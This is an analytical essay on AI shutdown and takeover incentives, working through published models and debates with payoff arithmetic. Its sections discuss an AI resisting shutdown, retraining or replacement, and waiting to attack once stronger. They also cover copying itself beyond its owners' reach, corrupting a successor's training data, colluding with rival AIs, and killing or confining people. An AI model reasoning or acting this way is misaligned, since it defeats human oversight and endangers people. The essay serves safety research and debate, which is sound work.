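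Making an AI impatient could weaken its incentive to prevent shutdown, but Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that it would also make the AI less useful. Imagine an AI whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. Suppose people will shut it down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing them. It can discover 50 facts today and then be shut down, or none today and 101 tomorrow, so it spends today preventing shutdown. Thornley proves a general version for agents with consistent preferences that can rank any two outcomes. The more patient such an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control whether its shutdown button is pressed later. In some cases, it would try to cause its own shutdown.

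An impatient AI avoids this temptation because it cares less about results that take time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a result 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, compared with about 60% at 0.99. Few people would want an AI with the lower factor for a long research project. Thornley sees some promise in the approach, but says its success depends on whether people can ensure that a useful AI would lose more than it gained by tampering with the shutdown button.

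Saklakov goes beyond these calculations and claims that an AI with no built-in aversion to harming people would confront them under almost any reward function. He credits the underlying result to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) in one footnote and to Turner and colleagues in another. *The Off-Switch Game* studies a robot that is unsure what its user wants, and proves nothing about randomly drawn reward functions. Turner and colleagues did prove a theorem of roughly the right kind, but it guarantees only a tie or a majority among rearrangements of a goal, which is much weaker than "almost all". The impatient AI is also a counterexample within Saklakov's own model, because its reward is not unusual and it still loses by confronting people.

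### If the attempt might fail

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always works. That might fit a superintelligence, but a moderate-power AI could lose. In an extension that is not in Saklakov's paper, the attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and yields nothing. Confrontation is then worth qγr/(1 − γ) − C. If C is zero, the patient AI gains from confrontation only when 99q exceeds 50.25, which requires a chance of success above about 51%. If C is 10r whether or not the attempt works, the threshold rises to about 61%.

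The table shows how the threshold changes when the attempt itself is free.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying under control | Value of a successful confrontation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99r | 99r | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.17r | 99r | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17r | 9r | No chance is high enough |
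| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r | 58% |

The patient AI will try to prevent its shutdown at much worse odds of success when people are quick to shut it down, because it has less to lose. People who rely on quick shutdown for safety therefore face a tradeoff. A higher chance of shutdown stops a misbehaving AI sooner, but it also makes a long-shot attempt to resist more attractive.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. If nobody notices the failed attempt and the patient AI loses only one step's reward, a success chance of about 2% is enough. The AI therefore has much more reason to probe its safeguards in a fairly safe way than to attack openly. If failure leaves the AI worse off than shutdown would, perhaps because people respond by building a machine that works against its goal, it needs a success chance above 51%.

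Saklakov's AI attacks at once or never because waiting doesn't improve its chances, but a real AI might expect to grow stronger. Suppose the patient AI has a 40% chance of success now and knows it will have a 90% chance in 20 steps. Attacking now is worth 39.6r, and never attacking is worth 50.25r. Working normally for 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 76r, even allowing for the risk that people shut it down in the meantime. Soares and colleagues describe the same danger, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in an AI that pursues its programmers' goal only until it is strong enough to escape correction.

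These figures are all for a risk-neutral AI, which values a reward twice as large twice as much. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a test question that shows how a different attitude to risk could change the choice. The AI chooses between two gambles, labelled "cooperate" and "steal". Cooperating has an 82% chance of paying $749 and otherwise pays nothing. Stealing has an 80% chance of paying $1,810 or more, a 6% chance of paying $10.50 and a 14% chance of paying nothing. A risk-neutral agent steals, because the average payment is more than twice as large. A moderately cautious agent cooperates, because it mostly wants to avoid ending up with little or nothing, and the chance of that is 20% if it steals and 18% if it cooperates.

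An extremely cautious agent also steals, because it cares mainly about avoiding zero, and the "steal" gamble has a lower chance of that outcome. Caution could therefore make an AI demand better odds before attacking, but only if the AI has the right amount of caution. The question is about money, so it is only indirect evidence about shutdown.

Tarsney thought the most interesting thing left to calculate was the probability that an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. The thresholds in the table don't give this probability because they apply only to an AI that earns the same reward at every step.

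### Does the motive make conflict inevitable?

Saklakov then adds humans as a second player. They can trust the AI or "preempt" it by trying to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. According to Saklakov's theorem, if the AI loses nothing by confronting people, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists. Either people will expect betrayal and attack first, or the AI will attack first.

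If the AI gains by attacking people who trust it, then by definition trust and cooperation can't be a Nash equilibrium. If attacking would leave the AI exactly as well off, peace is still a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense, since neither side gains by changing its choice. The stronger claim, that conflict must follow, depends on several assumptions about the humans.

Saklakov assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, and that each knows the other knows, but also argues that checking an AI's incentives may be computationally intractable. Suppose people are unsure whether an AI is hostile. They gain 10 from running a cooperative AI, lose 990 if a hostile one takes over, and get 0 if they shut it down in time. They should then leave the AI running only if they put the chance that it is hostile below 1%, so depending on their estimate, they could leave a hostile AI running or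 shut down a harmless one.

The theorem also depends on early shutdown being bearable for people. Saklakov calls early shutdown their dominant strategy when the AI has nothing to lose, but in the paper's payoff table they do better by trusting an AI that would cooperate. If people depended on the AI for electricity or medicine, and would lose 90 units of payoff by shutting it down, they should tolerate up to a 10% chance that it is hostile.

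The one-player model also assumes that the AI moves at the first opportunity and always wins, so people never get the chance to preempt it. If people can move first, the AI is no longer certain to succeed, and its incentive to fight is smaller than the formula implies. They might also shut it down without a fight.

The most important assumption is that the AI's incentive stays the same whatever people do. Saklakov calculates this incentive with a fixed chance of shutdown, p, but defines trust as letting the AI continue without intervening. If people never intervened, p would be zero, and staying under control would be worth 100r to the patient AI, while confrontation would be worth 99r − C. The AI would prefer peace even if C were zero and confrontation were certain to work, so a peaceful equilibrium would exist after all. If the AI expected shutdown at the next step, staying under control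 would be worth only r, and it would fight. Saklakov acknowledges that expecting an attack would strengthen the AI's incentive, but leaves this out of the theorem.

To keep peace with the patient AI when it could win with certainty and without losses, people would have to hold the chance of shutdown below about 0.01% per step. An AI with only a 50% chance of winning would accept a 1% chance of shutdown. But people would be giving up most of their ability to correct a machine whose goals they might dislike, and the AI would have to believe that they would keep their commitment. Fear might still drive both sides to attack, but that is a separate problem.

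The AI can also lower p peacefully, for example by being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. If that cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, staying under control would be worth 91r to the patient AI instead of 50r. The AI would then gain from confrontation only if it lost less than about 8r in the process. An AI could behave this well without having good goals, but as long as the behaviour kept p low, it would remove most of the AI's reason to fight.

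### Retraining and replacement

Retraining counts as shutdown in this argument, even if the AI keeps running for years. Soares and colleagues explain that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. Learning that its programmers intended a different goal doesn't change this, because the agent isn't trying to do what they intended. It has a reason to convince them that it already has the goal they intended. If they penalise deception, it may just look for ways to mislead them that its instructions don't define as deception.

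In Saklakov's model, p should therefore include the chance of retraining and replacement as well as of deletion, but these outcomes aren't always equally bad for the AI. Suppose the only threat to the patient AI is a 1% chance per step that people will retrain it into a system that serves its old goal half as well. Staying under control is then worth about 75r instead of 50r, and the AI needs a 76% chance of success for confrontation to be the better choice. If the only threat were replacement by a newer model that served the same goal equally well, staying under control would be worth the full 100r and the AI would have no reason to resist.

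### Why removing the threat need not mean killing

Saklakov's "confrontation" covers disabling an off-switch, evading oversight and using force. The model treats these as the same action because they all bring the chance of shutdown to zero and differ only in how much they reduce the AI's payoff. An AI that follows the calculation will choose the effective method that reduces its payoff least. Suppose the patient AI can copy itself to computers beyond its owners' reach, which reduces its payoff by 2r, or kill everyone, which reduces it by 40r. If both methods make it completely safe, copying is worth 97r and killing is worth 59r.

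Killing people can benefit the AI only if milder methods leave some danger. If people who had lost control of the AI still had a 0.1% chance per step of stopping it, the patient AI's future after confrontation would be worth about 90r instead of 99r. It would then gain by killing them only if the extra loss from doing so, compared with the milder method, was less than about 9r. An AI with a discount factor of 0.999 would gain by removing the same danger if the extra loss was less than about 499r. A very patient AI might therefore accept a large loss to remove a small threat, but killing would still have to be the way to remove it with the smallest loss.

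People may also be useful to the AI. If the patient AI's reward fell by 10% without human labour, a future with everyone dead would be worth 89.1r. That is less than the 90r it could expect if people stayed alive and a small danger remained, so killing them would leave it worse off even if the killing itself did not reduce its reward.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual case for catastrophe skips a similar step. An AI might avoid shutdown in many situations but still accept it when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the things an AI might want. It might also take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. Saklakov's model excludes this possibility because shutdown occurs at random and so gives the AI no information. An AI that cared only about paperclips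 would heed such a warning only if the danger threatened its paperclips, but the warning could be enough to stop an AI that gave human welfare even modest weight.

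## Why might the prospect of rival AIs turn an AI against humans?

Even an AI that nobody can switch off may have to deal with other AIs. Humans would be weak opponents for a superintelligence, but they know how to build AIs that could threaten it, so it might want to stop them. It might also destroy the resources people need to survive while fighting a rival AI, or attack humans early because its makers are about to replace it with another AI.

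### People who could build another superintelligence

In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even an AI with no feelings about people would have a reason to get rid of them. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them, and the second might be able to threaten the first even if people could not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to protect everything it builds from whatever they create next.

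The argument requires the new AI to have different goals from the first. If two AIs both want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, each helps the other. People must also still be able to build a rival after the first AI has taken control, which would be hard if that AI controlled the supply of advanced chips.

Suppose an AI that controls the world values its position at 100. If it leaves people alone, there is a 10% chance that they will build an equally powerful AI that takes half of everything, so its expected loss is 5. If it closes the factories that make advanced chips, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to 0.05. Closing the factories is therefore worth up to 4.95 to the AI, and killing everyone as well would gain it at most another 0.05. Soares would probably dispute the 0.1%, because people would try to evade any monitoring, though according to one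 reply to the post, even several superintelligent guards per person would take very little of such an AI's resources.

### One dominant AI or several?

A newcomer threatens an established AI only if it lasts long enough to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, use this idea to ask whether the future will belong to one dominant AI or to several. Their model compares three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI's development runs behind the first's. The attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. The defence time is how long the second AI needs to make itself safe. The first AI ends up alone if it attacks and:

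attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AI can start building a defence 15 days after the first can start preparing its attack, and the defence takes 3 days to build, the second AI is safe after 18 days. An attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late, and both AIs survive. If the second AI is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the first AI is ready to strike 54 days before its rival can start building a defence.

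Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. When the estimates could be off by a few days, the chance that only one AI survives is about 0.3% in the example with the 15-day lag and almost 100% with the 60-day lag. Lengthening the 15-day lag to 27 days, with everything else the same, would raise the chance to 50%.

The formula favours the AI that is ahead, and cyberwarfare may increase that advantage. If each side has time to find just one security flaw in the defender's systems, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. But with enough time and money, a defender could find and fix nearly all its flaws, which might shift the advantage to defence.

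A lead can also matter more than its length suggests. Bostrom imagines a leading AI with a six-month head start. It takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. At that time, a rival developing at the same pace is still three months away from driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model leaves out this effect because timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds in it, however unequal the two sides are.

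Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack its rivals in most cases unless failure would bring a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. It would be more cautious if it didn't know that it was ahead, since an undetected rival might be ahead and strike while it was preparing its own attack and had no defence. It would also be more cautious if it had more rivals. If an AI has an independent 90% chance of disabling each rival, it has a 59% chance of disabling all of them if there are five, and a 35% chance if there are ten.

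These attacks are on other AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model fits a conflict with humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. But an AI that wanted to disable a rival for good might also have to deal with the people who own and guard the rival's data centres, and with its makers, who could restart it from a backup.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful AIs would be safer for people than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 90% chance that a single dominant AI would not share them. Among a hundred AIs, about ten would share them, and people might form alliances with some of the others. This assumes that whether one AI shares human values is independent of whether the others do. If all hundred were trained similarly, there might instead be a 10% chance that they all shared human values and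 a 90% chance that none did.

Humans could be at risk even if the AIs were at peace with one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a fairly stable mixture of competing and cooperating AIs, but also the possibility that their population would grow rapidly as they copied themselves. Even without a war, they would then compete with people for land and energy.

### If AIs fight one another

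Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could become civilian casualties of a long war among AIs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In a reply to Soares, he guessed that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. That delay would hardly matter to an AI with no competitors, but it might cause an AI at war to lose.

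Suppose two equally strong AIs are fighting for control of the world, and each can double its industry every two months. If one spares the human habitat and so starts a month late, its opponent always has about 1.41 times as much industry. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its industry, the AI that spares the habitat has a 41% chance and its opponent 59%. The table gives the chances of winning, with the first AI's listed first.

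| | Second AI spares the habitat | Second AI strips it |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI spares the habitat** | 50, 50 (people live) | 41, 59 (people die) |
| **First AI strips it** | 59, 41 (people die) | 50, 50 (people die) |

For an AI that cares only about winning, stripping the habitat is the dominant strategy, because it raises the AI's chance of winning by 9 percentage points whatever the other AI does. Both AIs therefore do it. People die, and each AI has the same 50% chance of winning that it would have had if both had left the habitat intact.

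Rival AIs could refrain from stripping the Earth if both cared enough about people. If each valued human survival as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning, neither would gain by stripping the Earth first. But once one did, people would die anyway, and the other would have no reason not to join in. Each AI would therefore have to trust its enemy to keep sparing people.

War or a hard-fought takeover could also give AIs a reason to kill people deliberately. Christiano suggests that fairly weak AIs might threaten to kill people to make humans back down, and then carry out the threat. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists killing to win or keep power among the possible causes of death, along with industrial expansion that would kill people by default.

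Soares answered that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would end such a conflict quickly. If Soares is right, war among AIs is a smaller danger than Christiano thinks. But that also weakens Soares's argument about a second superintelligence, because the more easily the first AI can dominate everyone else, the less it has to fear from a competitor that a defeated humanity builds later.

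### Attack now or wait?

Both arguments are mostly about AIs that are already very powerful. A moderate-power AI has a different problem, because it may not get the chance to become powerful. Say it has a 20% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a chance x that people will first replace it with an AI that has other goals. If a takeover is worth 1 to it, and failure and replacement are both worth 0, attacking now is worth 0.2. Waiting is worth more if:

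(1 − x) × 0.6 > 0.2

This holds when x is below two-thirds. AI companies release new models so often that a higher chance of replacement within a year is quite plausible.

As with retraining, the AI loses less if it is replaced by a successor that partly serves its goal. With an 80% chance of replacement, waiting is worth 0.12 if the successor is worthless to the AI. If being replaced is worth a tenth as much to it as a takeover, waiting is worth 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, the same as attacking. If ordinary work under human control is worth more to the AI than attacking or waiting, it does best never to attack.

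The AI might also try to delay its successor. Reducing the chance of replacement from 80% to 50% would raise the value of waiting from 0.12 to 0.3. The AI might corrupt the new model's training data, or persuade people that the new model was dangerous. Without harming anyone directly, either tactic would restrict what people could build, and warning people about the new model might look like responsible behaviour.

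AIs from other companies can create a similar deadline. If an AI has to defeat humanity and then win a fight among all the AIs in which each has an equal chance, its overall chance is its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. An AI with one rival and a 5% chance against humanity starts with an overall chance of 2.5%. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, its overall chance rises to about 7.9% after four years, so it does better to wait. If the number of AIs triples every year instead, its overall chance falls by a third each year, so it does best to act immediately.

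This model is crude, because it rules out alliances and assumes that only one AI can survive. But it implies that AIs that improve slowly have the most reason to attack early, although they are unlikely to win. If so, people might see several failed attempts before they faced a dangerous one.

A failed attack by an AI would show people which safeguards it had got past and how it had hidden its intentions, and would give them a better reason to slow down. If five AIs attacked one after another, each with a 20% chance of success, and people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one attack succeeded would be 67%. If the first AI had a 20% chance and people could halve the next attacker's chance after every failure, it would be 34%.

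Learning from failed attempts might be dangerous because, as Redwood Research points out, they could also kill many people. The lessons might also be misleading, since the failures would come from AIs that stood to lose by waiting. People could become good at stopping hasty attackers while a stronger, more patient AI waited unnoticed. If people replaced models faster after each failure, the next AI would have more reason to attack early, but its chance of winning would be 20% instead of 60%.

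### Would an AI build its own rivals?

The prospect of stronger AIs could also restrain an AI. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power, and to get some it has to switch on a specialist AI whose goal is to accumulate power. But the specialist would then be stronger and would take all the resources for its own goal, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. It does better to leave the specialist off, get its steel by trade, and make some paperclips. It can still switch on AIs that do research, because they have no power to seize anything.

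In Gans's view, telling the specialist to hand over whatever it seizes doesn't solve the problem. The specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep gathering resources instead of switching itself off.

The result depends on the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by creating separate specialist AIs and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. Gans concedes that an AI able to improve itself while keeping its original goal would escape the problem, and the danger to humans would return. An AI might also gain a good deal of power without becoming more capable, for instance by earning money or running more copies of itself.

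Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to do without these assumptions. Salib argues that an AI that wants to improve itself faces the same problem as people building a stronger AI, which is how to give it the right goals. Copying its own goal may not help. If an AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, a stronger AI with a copy of that goal will value only its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel. They would not have this conflict if both valued the total number of paperclips, but training might still give the stronger AI instrumental goals that its maker did not intend.

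Salib argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself may do so if it does not yet recognise the danger, or if it has learned to align its successor. Salib thinks AIs are more likely to recognise the danger before they can prevent it, as humans have. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

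An AI that fears stronger AIs has a reason to stop people from building them, as well as a reason not to build them itself. Gans's AI has no power to stop anyone, but a moderate-power AI might have enough to try. It wouldn't be safe if it alone held back, because companies could keep developing other models and replace it. Salib suggests that AIs could resist improvement together, since they may be better than humans at solving such collective problems. If they are, they might also be better at acting together against people.

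### Could AIs come to terms?

An AI might also make itself less threatening. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could have reason to change its final goal so that others would trust it. This is an exception to Bostrom's expectation that AIs would try to keep their goals.

For example, a paperclip AI could make 100 tonnes of paperclips if people left it running, but they distrust it, so there is only a 20% chance that they will, and its expected output is 20 tonnes. If it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to people's wishes, it will make only 50 tonnes if left running, but the chance of that might rise to 90%, which gives an expected output of 45 tonnes. It should therefore change its goal even by the standard of the old one. This works only if people can see, at least partly, that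 the change is real. If they can't, the AI gains nothing by changing and might do better to pretend.

Miller and colleagues expect the amount an AI changes its goals to depend on the competition. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change them, and one with a few powerful neighbours would probably change them somewhat. Among many equals, where falling slightly behind could be fatal, AIs would give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whatever helped them survive. Their goals would end up nearly identical, but they would not necessarily be allies, since each might be trying to ensure its own survival. Those goals also might not leave room for people, unless people were still strong enough for their trust to matter.

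AIs could also keep their goals and bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly assume that they won't, because a stronger AI could accept a weaker one's concessions and then attack anyway, with more resources than before. AIs may be able to address this problem in ways that humans can't. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that they could exchange neural representations directly, without simplifying their ideas into words, and could respond to one another much faster. If this helped them verify each other's intentions, it would make the wars that Christiano fears less likely, but it would also make it easier for them to plot against humans.

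Any such plot would be vulnerable to informers. If an AI's present position is worth 55 to it and sole control of the world is worth 100, an equal share in a two-AI takeover that is certain to work is worth only 50. The AI would do better to warn people, as long as they believe it and leave it running afterwards. That share is worth even less if the takeover might fail or the partner might turn on it later. But if the AI expects people to replace it soon, its present position might be worth only 30. It would join a plot with more than a 60% chance of success, provided that it trusted its partner to share control.

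## Would an AI in control gain enough from killing people to do it?

Suppose an AI has taken control, so that people can't switch it off and it has no rivals to fear. Most of its reasons to fight are gone, but people still use land and energy that it could put to other uses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that this alone would lead an indifferent AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied that such an AI would gain so little from killing people, compared with what it already had, that almost anything else it cared about could determine whether it did so.

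### What there is to take

An AI could burn living matter for energy to pursue its goal better or faster. The sun offers far more energy, and an AI that wanted as much as possible might surround it with collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would then freeze, even if the AI had no use for anything on it. Soares argues that the AI wouldn't have to choose between mining asteroids, as people often suggest, and using what is on Earth. If it is indifferent to people, it will take anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

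That follows if the AI is indifferent, but the size of the gain still matters, because a small gain is easy to outweigh. The sun shines in all directions, so at the Earth's distance d its light covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the sun's output is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

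Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares an AI giving up that much sunlight to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because he could easily afford to.

The essay replies to people who think superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky thinks its size makes almost no difference. An AI with no wish to keep people alive wouldn't leave a gap for them in its sphere of solar collectors, because it would lose a little energy by doing so. If it did want to keep them alive, it could do so even in a much smaller solar system, because people need so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five parts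 in a million of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but even a thousand times as much would be less than 1% of that sunlight.

An AI would gain even less from the energy in living matter. The sun gives off as much energy in about 1.4 seconds as the Earth has received from it over the past hundred years, and living things have stored only a tiny fraction of that amount.

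### Why sparing people would slow the AI down

These shares apply to an AI that already has the sun. At the start it has only the Earth, and how it uses the Earth determines how soon it gets everything else. Soares's point about living matter is mostly about speed. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets off earlier can reach more of them.

Christiano thinks burning living matter would add very little speed. He considers the by-products of rapid industry a more believable and much more important danger to people than a Dyson sphere.

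Waste heat from an AI's industry might make the Earth unlivable even if the AI didn't want anyone dead. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose an AI's industry starts at that level and doubles every two months, running on nuclear fusion or some other source that adds heat beyond what the Earth absorbs from sunlight. After a little over two years, it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, so the Earth would have to shed twice as much heat as before. A planet sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to become about 19% hotter, a rise of roughly 50°C. Crops would fail long before it got that hot.

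The AI could avoid this by moving its heavy industry into space early, or by pausing while it built shelters for people. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month. He put the whole gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A crude calculation gives a figure in that range. If an AI expects to go on using resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time.

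The AI would lose far less by leaving people sunlight than it would from the delay. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars in each. If it let people keep the entire sun for good, it would give up one part in 10²⁰ of those stars, a loss about 800 million times smaller than the loss from the month's delay. Arnault's $77 is therefore the right comparison only for an AI that will never leave the solar system. If the AI will leave, almost all of what it loses by sparing people comes from waiting for them.

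### How a tiny preference could decide the matter

Let g be the AI's gain from killing everyone, as a share of all its resources, and let c be the share it would give up to keep people alive. It kills them if:

g > c

Christiano puts g, the AI's gain from killing people, between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹. If c, its concern for them, is a millionth, that concern outweighs the gain at least a thousandfold and the AI lets people live. If c is minus a millionth, because the AI would slightly prefer a world without people, it kills them even if g is zero. The size of the gain therefore affects the outcome only when c is within about a billionth of zero. For this reason, Christiano thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would care a tiny amount, one way or the other, and complained that Soares's post hardly discusses it.

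Humans easily meet this threshold. A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most of their members doubt. An AI could also have a negative c without hating humans. For example, it might want the Earth in particular to become a giant data centre. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes on fatalities imagined an AI that slightly wanted to save the ecosystem, or to maximise obedience to the law, and whose plan for doing so killed everyone.

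Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote those notes for Redwood Research, accepts most of Christiano's argument but lists cases in which slight concern would not be enough. One is an impatient AI. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, delaying all its plans by a month loses about one part in 1,200 of their value, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover and be readier to accept a deal, so it is less likely to be in control. Another case is neglect. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, and an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might never act on this one.

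The commenter who imagined the ecosystem-saving AI also raised a harder problem, which is that an AI that cares slightly about people might not be willing to spend a slight share of its resources on them. With a billion galaxies in reach, a billionth of the AI's resources is a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

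Two AIs that each control a billion galaxies could treat humans differently depending on how they value human survival. The first sets aside a millionth of its resources for human survival, however much it has. That is a thousand galaxies, so it can easily give up one to spare people. The second puts a fixed value on each life. A commenter on Redwood Research's version of the notes described such an AI, which loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would therefore kill eight billion people to gain anything more than eight million stars. The commenter expected it to spare people, and it would give up the solar system to do so. But if sparing them took even a trillionth of its resources, which is a hundred million stars, it would kill everyone. It would have to value each life at about 13 units to give up that much, and at about 12,500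 units to give up a galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind of concern, and that people often have it. He wrote that even those who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems true, but perhaps because most people strongly object to killing, which is much more than slight concern. An AI might learn a similar objection from human writing. It might also learn how to trade lives against factories or data centres, and apply the same exchange rate to galaxies.

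### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares replies to Christiano that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on what it wants. He accepts that some concern might arise by accident, and in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But he expects the AI to build an improved version of that thing rather than preserve the originals. People trying to preserve a wilderness might redesign it so that its animals no longer suffered, and the resulting animals might not be much like the original ones. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value human approval could get more of it from simple simulations that never stopped applauding.

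Christiano finds this overconfident because preferences form in messy ways, and humans would be important to almost any AI they built, as its makers and as the first minds it dealt with. He thinks the chance that such an AI would care about humans a little could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Yudkowsky uses a counting argument against luck of this kind. If Arnault gave away his fortune at random in gifts of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI whose concerns were picked at random would therefore almost certainly care about something other than people. But like the theorems about random goals, this argument assumes a random choice. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for being helpful to humans, so an AI is much more likely to care about people than about most other things. It is also more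 likely to dislike people, or to take some distorted interest in them that they would find horrible.

Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. He agrees that an AI wouldn't kill people if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from the same matter. The example suggests that if an AI cared only slightly about humans, the species might survive, as horses did, but in numbers and conditions that suited the AI.

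All this assumes that the AI wants as much energy as it can get. If it wanted only a few gigawatts, as it might, people would have little to fear from its energy use. Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will stay so modest, because a company that built an unambitious AI would consider it a failure and build another. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program during a security test in 2024. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test set-up, started a new copy, and had it print the secret that o1 was meant to steal. o1 was impressively persistent at an assigned task, but that isn't much evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources after finishing one.

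His other reason is that training might give an AI a goal with a hundred pieces, at least one of which would probably always benefit from a little more energy. This is plausible, and it would be enough to make the AI want all of the sun's energy. But it also supports Christiano's argument, because a goal with more pieces is more likely to include one that concerns people.

### Guarding people or removing them

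If people remain a danger, for example because they could build another AI, the AI has to deal with them. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them. The commenter who suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person estimated that this would take well under a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards could also look after people's housing and infrastructure, using only technology that the AI already used to protect everything else it owned.

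The commenter is right about the energy. Ten guards per person, each using a kilowatt, would together use 80 terawatts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the sun's output. The risk that guarding fails is harder to bound. If confined people had even a one-in-a-billion chance of completely ruining the AI's plans, the expected loss would be a billionth of everything it had, which is the top of Christiano's range for the entire gain from killing them. For an AI with no concern for people, that would be reason enough to kill. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That estimate seems very hard to check. But the AI would already need protection against faults in its own machines and against copies of itself that went wrong, and a closely watched population without advanced computers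 might be a very small danger by comparison.

Confinement also comes in cheaper and dearer forms. Redwood Research's notes rank three of them by cost:

- Keeping the Earth livable would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources. In the comments, Greenblatt guessed at a delay of probably less than a year.
- Moving people into shelters, while industry boils the oceans outside, would cost less. Greenblatt thought that rounding everyone up would probably take under a month.
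- Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software, known as uploading, might cost only about a trillionth.

An AI that cared very slightly about people might spend resources only on the last of these. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as killing them unless they would accept it on reflection. Soares is stricter and says nearly every future he can foresee for humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death.

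### An AI that could still lose

An AI that is still fighting for power has much more at stake than a month's delay. Suppose it has a 90% chance of holding on to power, and killing most people would raise this to 91%. The extra percentage point is worth 1% of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive would spare them once it was secure, but would kill them while it was still fighting. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt expects an AI's slight concern for people to do little to prevent deaths during a takeover, although strong concern might.

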